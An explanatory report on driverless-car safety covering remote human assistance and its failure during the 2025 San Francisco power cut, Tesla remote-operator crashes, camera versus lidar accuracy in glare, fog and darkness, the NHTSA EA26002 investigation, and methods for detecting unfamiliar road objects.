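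A Waymo car can request help from a person when its software is uncertain. In SAE's example of the empty bag in the road, a remote assistant supplied the piece of general knowledge that the software lacked. If remote help always worked, the car would not need general-purpose reasoning.

Remote human help can work only if the car notices that it needs help, can wait safely, and gets a correct answer soon enough. A remote helper can't respond in time to prevent a collision that is a second away, and Waymo says that its cars' requests for help are not meant for avoiding collisions.

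In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, lets its remote staff give only advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, says that a truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Waymo's letter describes a similar arrangement, in which the car sends a question, an agent answers within seconds, and the car decides whether to use the answer. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle. In one case the car put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

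Remote driving is different because the person steers and brakes. Tesla says in its own letter that its operators may take direct control as a last resort, for instance to move a car stuck in a bad position. They can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

| Company | Can a remote person drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
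| Waymo | No, though it has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, so far used only in training | About 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Zoox | No | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |

The delay figures come from the letters and from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles per hour, a car covers about 1.3 metres in that time. Delay matters much less when a remote operator only advises the car, because the car keeps monitoring the road while it waits and can reject an outdated answer.

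A car's ability to refuse remote guidance is not a complete safeguard. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that examines transport accidents, into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo's cars are supposed to check paths against traffic laws, but that check is of little use if the car has accepted false information about the scene. Remote humans can therefore add errors as well as knowledge, though one case isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

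### How often the cars ask

The number of requests for remote help per mile would best measure how much a fleet depends on people, but all seven companies refused to disclose it. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. It said better software had "materially reduced" the rate over time, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers.

Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any given time for 3,000 vehicles, which together drive more than four million miles a week. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, so the agents are not driving the cars or watching them continuously. About half of the agents are in the Philippines.

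However, we can't tell from the staffing alone whether a car gets human advice several times a trip or once a week. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of cover a week, or one hour for every 340 miles the fleet drives. If an answer takes 30 seconds, an agent who never paused could give 120 answers an hour, or one for every three miles. The true rate must be lower, because agents need slack and take breaks.

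### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars were already designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution left over from the early days of the service. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up and some cars waited in the road.

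SFMTA quotes more detailed figures that Waymo later gave California's regulator. Between noon and 11pm, 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area, and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. That is about two stops per car and roughly one for every four or five dark signals crossed, though some of the stops may have happened away from those signals. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve.

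A stopped car is safe for its passengers but not always for other people. One stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a street near a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, most of it on hold. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55pm, but the city received the most reports between 6pm and 8pm because cars that were already stuck still needed help.

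A rough calculation shows why a system that copes well on a normal day can fail like this. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds. On average, that keeps 25 agents busy, so 70 are plenty. Now suppose 829 cars keep arriving at dark traffic signals. All 70 agents working nonstop could give 140 answers a minute, or one answer per car about every six minutes. A car that needed an answer after every two minutes of driving would spend about four minutes waiting for each one. The staffing, like a set of redundant sensors, works as long as the problems are independent, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

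The cars had the right rule and mostly applied it, so they didn't lack understanding in any deep sense. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the problem an "operational management failure" and not a software fault. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Such a jam is hard to clear if remote assistants deal with each car separately, because one car may have to move before another can.

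Waymo's remedy was to give all its cars the missing context at once. Its director of product management said the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). That should work well for another power cut, because the same instruction applies to every car. It would do less after an earthquake, which SFMTA wants companies to plan for, because one car might face fallen bricks, another a gas leak and a third a crowd in the road. No single message would cover all of these, so each car would need either to understand its own situation or to have its own human adviser. This is the best argument for putting more reasoning in the car, and the power cut strengthens it, even though a lack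 of reasoning was not the cars' main problem that day.

### Five crashes with a remote driver

Tesla's crash reports show how remote driving can go wrong. Companies must report crashes of automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, but Tesla kept its descriptions of these crashes confidential until May 2026. In July 2026, Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* described three crashes in which a remote operator was driving, and the wording of Tesla's reports supports this. In November 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, by Motorhead, a blogger critical of Tesla, counted five such crashes, including those three.

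| Date and place | Why the operator took over | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not go forward | Went up a kerb into a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor wanted help with navigation | Hit a temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | Hit a hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

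Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* quotes the descriptions of both Austin crashes, and NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) states that the teleoperator "took over vehicle control" before the January one. NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026) is less explicit about the Houston crash, describing an operator who "continued to recover the vehicle" and hit the stump, but Tesla listed the driver as remote on the form. The evidence for the other two crashes is weaker because it rests on Motorhead's reading of the filings. According to Motorhead, the car had stopped or could not proceed in four of the five cases, and the report on the fifth doesn't say why an operator was needed.

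The crash reports cover only crashes, so Electrek's remark that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't show how risky the interventions are. Five crashes would be a poor record for 50 interventions and a good one for 50,000, and Tesla hasn't said how many there were. NHTSA also warns in its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* that the reports may be incomplete or unverified. The comparison with other companies is more informative. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, as one would expect if their staff only give advice.

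The crashes show that Tesla has relied on people to drive its cars as well as to give them information. An assistant who tells a car that a bag is empty leaves the driving to the car, but in Houston someone had to drive the car out of a dead end through a video link, and that person did not see the stump. The crashes don't by themselves mean that Tesla's system falls short of Level 4, because in most of them the car had already stopped, as the fallback requires, before the operator took over.

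### What Waymo concedes to its rivals

Waymo accepts much of what the other camps say. Its vision-language model works from camera images, so Waymo agrees that cameras supply what a car needs to interpret a strange scene, but it disputes that they can locate everything reliably enough. Thirumalai has also left the question open in principle, telling Mathews that if another company matched Waymo's safety at Waymo's scale with a different system, "that's great. We'll take that."

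Waymo agrees with those who favour a single network that fewer, larger models work better than many specialised ones. It says that what is relevant should be learned from data rather than set by "brittle human priors", and it trains its main model end to end. The remaining difference is that Waymo insists on readable intermediate outputs and a separate check at the end.

Waymo accepts much of the case for general-purpose reasoning, but it objects to letting a general-purpose model control the car. It uses a model trained on far more than driving because some scenes require that knowledge, and it keeps about 70 people on duty to answer questions the car can't settle alone. If requests for help per mile are falling, as Waymo says, its cars are gradually taking over work that remote staff used to do.

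## Whether cameras can measure the road in glare, fog and darkness

A camera system may misjudge the distance to a truck ahead or fail to detect it at all. Geometry largely determines the size of the distance errors, while light and weather have more influence on what the system misses.

### Why distance errors grow so fast

Suppose a car has two forward-facing cameras side by side. The truck appears in a slightly different place in each image, just as a finger held close to the face seems to jump when you close one eye and then the other. The farther away the truck is, the smaller the shift. By similar triangles,

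s = fB / Z

Here s is the shift in pixels, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the baseline (the gap between the cameras) and Z is the distance. Software measures s and calculates Z = fB / s. The slope of that curve has a size of fB / s², which equals Z² / fB. A small matching error e, in pixels, therefore causes a distance error of about

ΔZ ≈ Z²e / fB

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a baseline of 0.3 metres and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the results are:

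| Distance | Shift between images | Distance error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 m | 18.8 pixels | 0.4 m |
| 50 m | 12 pixels | 1.0 m |
| 100 m | 6 pixels | 4.2 m |
| 200 m | 3 pixels | 16.7 m |

Doubling the distance to an object quadruples the error in a stereo camera's depth estimate. Lidar avoids this because it times a pulse of light. A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres whether the object is near or far, and lidars made for cars are typically accurate to a few centimetres. But the returning pulse gets weaker with distance, and the laser points spread out. If neighbouring points are a tenth of a degree apart, they land about 17 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so only one or two may hit a small object.

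A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 15 + 90 = 105 metres to stop. At that distance, the camera pair's estimate is off by about 4.6 metres. If it overestimates the distance to a stationary truck by that much and the car brakes at the last possible moment, the car hits the truck at nearly 7 metres per second. But the measurement improves as the car gets closer, and braking at 5.3 instead of 5 metres per second squared would prevent the collision. An error of this size requires a safety margin but doesn't rule out cameras.

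Speed is harder to measure this way. If the pair measures the distance to a vehicle about 100 metres away twice, half a second apart and with independent errors, the calculated speed is typically wrong by about 12 metres per second. Radar measures speed directly from the Doppler shift, the change in the frequency of waves reflected by a moving object.

### What motion and learning add

A moving car can also compare images taken at different moments, using the distance it has travelled between them as the baseline. This works very well for a camera that faces sideways. At 15 metres per second, the car covers 3 metres in a fifth of a second, ten times the baseline in the example.

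It works much less well ahead of the car. When a car drives forward, everything in the image spreads outwards from the point it is heading for, and an object exactly at that point doesn't shift at all. For a stationary object that appears x pixels from the point, after the car has moved T metres, the error is roughly

ΔZ ≈ Z²e / xT

A car's forward motion helps its camera measure distance least for objects in the car's own path. If the car moves 3 metres towards a parked van that is 100 metres ahead and 20 metres to the side, the error in the estimated distance is about 2 metres. The error is about 40 metres for a tyre equally far ahead but only 1 metre to the side, because the tyre appears 20 pixels from the centre of the image and the van appears 400 pixels from it.

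At long range, a network that has learned how wide cars usually are can also estimate a car's distance from its width in the image. If it assumes 1.8 metres and the car is really 1.9 metres wide, its estimate is off by about 5 metres at 100 metres and 10 metres at 200. This error grows in proportion to distance, while a camera pair's error grows with the square of distance, so the network can do better than the pair at long range. However, this method depends on the object being a familiar kind.

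A driverless car can work out the time left before a collision from how fast an object grows in the camera image, without knowing the object's size, its distance or the speed of approach. If a stationary car's image widens from 36 to 42.4 pixels in half a second, the time left is 0.5 × 36 / 6.4, or about 2.8 seconds.

Sharper cameras reduce all these errors. Waymo (2026) says the newest cameras on its cars have 17 megapixels. Compared with 5-megapixel cameras covering the same view, they would cut the pair's error at a given distance by almost half. Waymo still doesn't rely on cameras for long range. Waymo (2024) describes a set of 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars that covers up to 500 metres. At that distance, the shift between the two images in the example would be just over one pixel.

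### How far behind lidar the cameras are

Camera networks have narrowed the gap with lidar on nuScenes since 2022, when BEVFormer scored 56.9% overall and the best lidar system in the same comparison scored 65.5%. In 2023 Wang, Liu and colleagues reported 67.6% for the camera network StreamPETR in *Exploring Object-Centric Temporal Modeling for Efficient Multi-View 3D Object Detection*. That was higher than the earlier lidar system's score, but 6.3 points below the 73.9% that Chen, Yu and colleagues reported for a newer lidar system the same year in *FocalFormer3D*.

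Those scores are a poor guide to driving at highway speed. The benchmark counts cars only within 50 metres, where the geometry makes it easier for cameras to estimate distance. It also averages results over four limits on how far a detection may be from the real object, and the loosest limit is 4 metres.

The gap was much wider on the stricter overlap test with Waymo's data, where BEVFormer scored 0.28 and a lidar system scored 0.87. For a car 4.5 metres long, a box of the right size fails the test if it is more than 1.5 metres too near or too far. The camera pair in the example reaches that error at 60 metres. Beyond that distance, it could detect every car and still fail the test on many of them. Much of the gap probably comes from cars that the cameras detected but misplaced, which is less dangerous than missing them.

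### What light and weather do to each sensor

Each pixel in a camera collects light during a brief exposure. In direct sun it can fill up and stop registering extra light, so detail in that part of the image is lost. In darkness the image is noisy because light arrives at random. If a pixel receives 100 photons on average, its count will vary by about 10 from one exposure to the next. If a dark coat reflects 100 photons into a pixel and the road behind it reflects 110, one pixel isn't enough to distinguish them. Averaging over many pixels helps, but it blurs small or distant objects.

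Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so darkness doesn't affect them and low sun affects them much less. Fog weakens a lidar's signal more than it weakens a camera's contrast, because the lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which the contrast of a dark object falls to 5%. When visibility is 100 metres, a camera still gets 22% of the contrast of an object 50 metres away, but a lidar pulse returns from it with only 5% of the strength it would have in clear air. Lidar can partly make up for this by timing the returning light, since light scattered by the droplets mostly comes back earlier than light from a solid object, while a camera adds all the light together.

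*A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2018) tested four lidars in a fog chamber and found that fog disturbed all of them. Radar works far better in fog because its waves, about 4 millimetres long, are hundreds of times larger than a fog droplet. Raindrops are closer in size to the waves, and in heavy rain a radar may lose roughly 40% of its signal over 100 metres and back. Radar's main weakness is still its coarse picture. At 100 metres, a radar that can separate directions one degree apart can't distinguish two objects less than about 1.7 metres apart.

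In *BEVFusion*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) compared a camera network, a lidar network and a combined one on nuScenes in different conditions, scoring each by average precision.

| Conditions | Cameras | Lidar | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 32.9% | 62.9% | 68.2% |
| Rainy | 33.7% | 59.2% | 69.9% |
| Day | 33.7% | 62.8% | 68.5% |
| Night | 13.5% | 35.4% | 42.8% |

Rain lowered lidar's score but barely changed the camera network's, so cameras are not always the weaker sensor in bad weather. At night, the camera network's score fell by 60% and lidar's by 44%. Lidar doesn't need daylight, so the night scenes must have been harder for reasons other than darkness. The camera network was weak by later standards, and the comparison doesn't cover fog or glare.

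Evidence on the worst conditions comes mostly from selected clips. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) describes several that Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov showed in a talk at Y Combinator's Startup School. In a Phoenix dust storm, the camera saw almost nothing while lidar clearly picked out a pedestrian at the roadside. On an unlit street, lidar showed children chasing dogs. The camera mostly missed what lidar detected in these scenes, but the clips don't show whether Tesla's cameras would have done as badly.

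### Investigation EA26002

The best public evidence about Tesla's cameras in poor visibility is a federal safety investigation. NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002) in March 2026. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the agency's analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving. It lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents for the agency to examine. The agency is concerned about conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust, which the car can't clear the way its wipers clear rain.

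The suspected defect is a failure of what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system. Tesla introduced this software when it began dropping radar in 2021. It is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either didn't detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, the car had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

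The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA doesn't explain why Tesla didn't identify a likely benefit in the other six.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how far the cameras can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked whether public claims by Tesla and Elon Musk were accurate, including claims that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions" and "can operate in all conditions".

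One request concerns "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had already handed over. NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system, and wants the emails, test records and technical reports behind it. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a safety benefit in radar. But the letter doesn't describe the contents, so the document could be a study of real crashes, an argument for keeping radar or something less significant.

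Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one on "Radar Saves Us" (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation still appeared to be open on 5 December, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina.

The nine crashes among 3.2 million cars can't be converted into a crash rate, because nobody has published how far the cars drove in poor visibility. NHTSA also thinks that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The investigation concerns a supervised, Level 2 system, but its findings matter for driverless cars too. Reliable detection of poor visibility is more important at Level 4, because the car has no driver to warn and must slow down or stop by itself.

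### Whether camera-only safety levels off

CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes Dolgov as saying that the safety curve of camera-only driverless cars "flattens out way too early". He adds that each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much effort as the one before. A developer who picks the technology with the fastest early progress may therefore find out very late that it can't become safe enough.

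For example, suppose that the cameras fail to register a danger once in 50,000 miles, and that no software can compensate. Suppose also that the software's own failures become ten times rarer with each generation.

| Software failures | All dangerous failures |
|---|---|
| One in 1,000 miles | One in about 980 miles |
| One in 10,000 miles | One in about 8,300 miles |
| One in 100,000 miles | One in about 33,000 miles |
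| One in 1,000,000 miles | One in about 48,000 miles |

The car becomes more than eight times safer with the first improvement but less than one and a half times safer with the last. Early on, nobody could tell from the overall record that the limit existed.

The logic is sound, but its importance depends on where the limit lies, and Dolgov gave no figure in the reported parts of the talk. The limit would hardly matter if software failed to make up for what the cameras missed only once in 100 million miles. Cars with lidar and radar have a limit too, but they should miss fewer dangers because one sensor can often register what another misses. Dolgov says the sensors are "not backups to each other", since the car always combines them, but they can also cover for a failure. He showed a Waymo that had caught a tree branch its wipers couldn't remove and used its other sensors to drive back to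 the depot. A camera-only car can do something similar only if its remaining cameras have an adequate view.

### Tesla's replies

Tesla's most technical reply is that it makes better use of the light its cameras collect. According to NHTSA, Tesla announced "direct photon-counting" in April 2025 and said it eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The idea is to give the network the sensor's raw brightness values instead of a picture processed for human eyes. Such processing compresses the range of brightness and can erase a faint outline near the sun, which the raw values could well preserve.

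Raw sensor data can't show an outline the sensor didn't record. If a pixel is full, its raw value is just the maximum, and if fog has scattered the light, the raw data record little besides the fog. "Eliminates" is therefore too strong a word for glare in general, and the method helps much less in fog or dust. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's test results and asked which cars have the feature.

More reasoning can't restore what the sensor missed. As Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios, "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much". But the AI can still infer that the sun may be hiding a crossing and that the car should slow down.

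A better answer is that the car can slow down, as human drivers do. With a half-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car that can see 50 metres can stop within that distance from 20 metres per second (45 mph). With 25 metres of visibility the limit is about 30 mph, and with 10 metres about 17 mph. The limits are lower on a wet road. 试驾备忘录 reports that Tesla released version 15 of Full Self-Driving in November 2026 with improved speed control in bad weather, but the only evidence it mentions that this works is an owner's account of driving in fog.

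Speed control fails if the car overestimates how far it can see, and NHTSA is investigating a similar failure. Slowing down also takes time. A car that comes over a hill into low sun at 30 metres per second covers 15 metres before it starts to brake. On a motorway, a car that brakes hard for glare may be hit from behind by a driver who can see clearly.

Tesla can also choose not to drive when visibility is too poor for its cameras. In effect it already does this in Austin, where the service closes at 11pm mainly because the cameras perform poorly in the dark. A system with this limit can still qualify as Level 4, but the limit is hard to reconcile with the claim that the system works in all conditions.

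### Whether a smaller domain closes the gap

Limiting a car to low speeds on city streets solves most of the distance problem. At 35 mph, a car needs about 32 metres to stop, and at that distance the camera pair's estimate is off by only 0.4 metres. Lidar's greater accuracy at 100 metres matters much less on city streets than on a motorway. Electrek, which is very critical of Tesla, concedes that camera-only cars can work in a small area at low speed, but regards that as a demonstration.

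Restricting a car's domain helps less with poor visibility. A company can avoid fog by checking the forecast and darkness by closing at dusk, although it would then lose its evening business. Low sun is harder to avoid because it comes on most clear days, often during the morning and evening rush. A building may shade the cameras on one block, but they may face the sun on the next. Dust can also blow in during a trip.

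A camera-only service can therefore be safe within a limited domain if its cars reliably detect when they are outside it and can stop somewhere safe using whatever vision remains. A suitable test would put an obstacle in front of the car in measured levels of glare, fog and darkness, and record how far away the car detected it and whether the car had already slowed enough to stop in time. NHTSA has asked Tesla for much of the underlying data, including detection distances in fog, smoke and glare and how long the system takes to detect that its visibility is reduced.

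## Whether the car must know what an unfamiliar object is

If a mattress falls off a van in front of a driverless car whose software has no category for mattresses, the car can still respond safely if it detects that something large and solid is in its lane. It would need to know more about a plastic bag, which it can drive over, or a fallen power cable, which it should keep well away from.

### Why a detector fails on something new

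A fixed-category detector scores each part of an image against every category it knows, usually including "background". Many detectors then use a function called softmax to turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score for category i, and the sum runs over all categories. If a region scores 4 for pedestrian, 1 for car and 0 for background, the formula gives a 94% probability of a pedestrian. Only the differences between scores matter, and the detector has no way to output "none of these", so a strange object that barely resembles anything might score 1, −2 and −3 and also get a 94% probability of being a pedestrian.

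Training also teaches the network to ignore anything that nobody labelled, because it counts as background. A new object can get a confident wrong label or no detection. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, note that networks tend to be overconfident about objects they have never seen, so low confidence is not a reliable sign that an object is unfamiliar. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones.

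Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured how well detectors find unusual objects in *CODA*. They searched more than a million driving scenes and picked out 1,500 containing something hazardous and unusual, such as a dog, a pushchair or a barrier. They counted an object as found if a detector drew a box in the right place, even if the label was wrong. The best detector's average recall was 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on ordinary scenes. Average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over stricter and looser requirements for how closely the box had to fit the object. A detector designed to flag unknown objects reached 8.3%.

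These scores exaggerate the problem for a commercial fleet. The selection process removed many objects that an ordinary detector had already found. Most of the objects in CODA are also traffic cones and barriers, and any company running driverless cars would train its detector on those, though it can only add categories that somebody has thought of.

### Finding the object without naming it

Occupancy grids mark a space as filled without identifying what fills it, and Li and colleagues used a similar idea to find candidates for CODA. Their software grouped lidar points into separate objects without using categories, then used camera images to discard buildings, trees and familiar road users. They tested it on a part of CODA that they had assembled without it. The software found 45% of the large unusual objects there, while a standard detector found 8%. When they accepted less exact boxes,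 the figures rose to 64% and 29%.

Geometry can evidently reveal many objects that a category-based detector misses, though this software still missed more than a third of the large ones. It also had lidar data, so a camera-only car might do worse.

### Flagging what does not fit

Anomaly detection scores each pixel or laser point by how poorly it fits the known categories. One method trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on pictures of unrelated objects, in the hope that its confidence will also be low for new objects on the road.

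The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark has two main tests. The anomaly track has 100 street scenes with unfamiliar things anywhere in the image, such as animals or odd vehicles. The obstacle track has 327 images with objects lying on the road, such as tree stumps and stuffed toys, and ignores everything outside the road. Average precision measures how well a method ranks anomalous pixels above normal ones. The object score counts whole objects and penalises misses and false alarms. The 2025 figures come from *OoDDINO* (2025), a system that first looks for suspicious objects and then adjusts how readily it flags the pixels inside and outside them.

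| Method | Anomaly track, average precision | Anomaly track, object score | Obstacle track, average precision | Obstacle track, object score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low softmax confidence (2021) | 28.0% | 5.9% | 15.7% | 6.9% |
| Trained to be unsure about unrelated objects (2021) | 85.5% | 34.5% | 85.1% | 54.2% |
| OoDDINO, best version for each score (2025) | 87.3% | 56.1% | 94.5% | 89.9% |

The object scores matter more for driving than the pixel scores, because a method can get most pixels right and still miss small objects. On the anomaly track, the best 2021 method found 147 of 262 objects and raised 421 false alarms, about four per image. OoDDINO did much better, especially on the road itself. The newer method in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) had lower object scores than OoDDINO, at 48.7% and 70.1%.

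OoDDINO wrongly flagged only 0.05% of normal road pixels when set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels. In an image of about two million pixels, that is roughly 400 pixels. They could be scattered specks, which a car can filter out by comparing successive images, or they could form a false obstacle. The system's detector still has difficulty with small obstacles, scoring 46.5% on them compared with 87% on large ones. Larger objects, such as a mattress, also look small from far enough away.

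Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *DriveOSS*, recording real objects such as ladders, shopping trolleys and cardboard boxes with a lidar and six cameras in clear and cloudy weather, rain, snow and darkness. When the best method caught 95% of the laser points on unknown objects, it also flagged 32.7% of the points on familiar things, too many for a car to brake for them all. Adding cameras to the lidar did not consistently improve the results.

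This result is less alarming than it looks because the methods judged each moment separately and had to recognise that an object was unknown, which is harder than detecting that something is there. The lidar had measured points on the unknown objects in these scenes, so a planner that keeps clear of anything solid on the road could avoid a ladder without classifying it as unknown.

### Matching objects to words

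An open-vocabulary detector compares parts of an image with written descriptions, so engineers can add "mattress" by typing the word instead of collecting and labelling pictures. Lin and Wang (2025), in *VL-SAM-V2*, point out that such a detector can still find only what is on the list it is given. An open-ended detector needs no list, because a vision-language model names whatever it finds in the image, but it is less accurate. On rare objects in a photo collection with 1,203 categories, the best version of Lin and Wang's system had an average precision of 47.2% with a list and 30.5% without one.

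*Training-Free Open-Ended Object Detection and Segmentation via Attention as Prompts* (2024) compared several detectors on CODA. Its own system, VL-SAM, prompts a vision-language model to name what is in the image and uses the model's attention to locate each object.

| System | Where the categories come from | Average recall | Recall when half overlap is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Fixed in training | 12.8% | 23.2% |
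| Grounding DINO | A list from a person | 12.6% | 21.7% |
| YOLO-World | A list from a person | 16.1% | 26.2% |
| LLaVA-Grounding | The model itself | 18.4% | 30.5% |
| VL-SAM | The model itself | 40.1% | 90.1% |

Given enough time, a system with broad knowledge can therefore find most of the objects that detectors missed in 2022. VL-SAM got much of its score by splitting each image into sections and using ten questions about the scene, which is slow. It also sometimes reported objects that were not there, and recall does not penalise false alarms. Newer models are faster and more accurate, but any system meant to control a car still needs to be checked for delays and false alarms.

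Words can also help reduce false alarms. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes software that traces the outline of the road and looks for gaps inside it, where something may be covering the surface. The software compares each gap with descriptions of 19 familiar categories, such as "car" and "person", and treats it as an anomaly if none matches with at least 80% confidence. The method can flag an object that nobody has listed, but only if the object leaves a visible gap in the road.

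Broad training alone does not make a model good at this task. In *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025), a large general-purpose vision model without special training had an average precision of 50% on a small set of road anomalies, compared with 95% for OoDDINO. *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation and Tracking* (2025) warns that open-vocabulary detectors put too much weight on single nouns and neglect words for relationships. Such a detector may find a person and a stop sign but miss that the person is holding the sign.

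### What different cases demand

Unusual cases differ in how much the car needs to know beyond shape and position.

| Case | What shape and position reveal | What else matters | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen mattress | A large object blocks the lane | Nothing | Brake or go around it |
| Plastic bag | A small object is in the lane | It is soft and light | Drive on |
| Flooded road | The surface is flat and looks free | The water may be deep | Stop or turn back |
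| Downed cable | A thin line, or nothing at all | It may be live | Keep well away |
| Ball rolling across the road | A small object will soon be out of the way | A child may follow it | Slow down at once |
| Worker holding a stop sign | A person, a pole and a sign | The sign is not a fixed one | Wait until the worker turns it |

If the car treats the bag as solid, it brakes needlessly, which is usually a minor mistake. The flood and the cable are more dangerous because an occupancy grid may show free space where the car must not go. A cable two centimetres thick fills very little of a grid cell half a metre across. Even if the car detects the cable, a planner given only its shape might steer the car within half a metre of it.

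Koopman stresses that a situation can be unusual even when every object in it is familiar. At a fixed stop sign, the car stops and then goes when the way is clear. If a construction worker is holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The car could still do the wrong thing even if its detector identified the person, the pole and the sign perfectly.

Identifying an object is not always enough, because the car must predict what would happen if it drove on. A plastic bag may be full of rubble, and a puddle may be deep. A large fleet probably records enough rolling balls for a network to learn to slow down for them, but live cables are so rare that the car would probably need knowledge from sources other than driving data.

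CODA-LM, a later version of CODA with questions in words, tests this difference by having models both describe unusual objects and suggest how to drive. *Towards Safe Mobility* (2026) reports that the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL gave the best driving suggestions of the existing models tested, including some adapted for driving. This is only modest evidence that broad knowledge helps a model judge how an object should affect driving, since models that answer well don't always plan good paths.

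### When to brake for something that may be a bag

The value of recognising an object depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose hitting a solid object costs 100 units and needless hard braking costs 2. These are invented figures, and they assume that braking prevents the collision. If p is the probability that the object is solid, driving on costs 100p on average and braking costs 2(1 − p). Braking is better when

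100p > 2(1 − p), or p > 2/102 ≈ 2%

| Chance that the object is solid | Average cost of driving on | Average cost of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 5 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The car should therefore drive on only if its estimated probability that the object is harmless is above 98%. That estimate has to match how often such objects are in fact harmless. If a network gives a probability of 99% but the objects are harmless only 90% of the time, the average loss is 10 units from driving on and 1.8 from braking.

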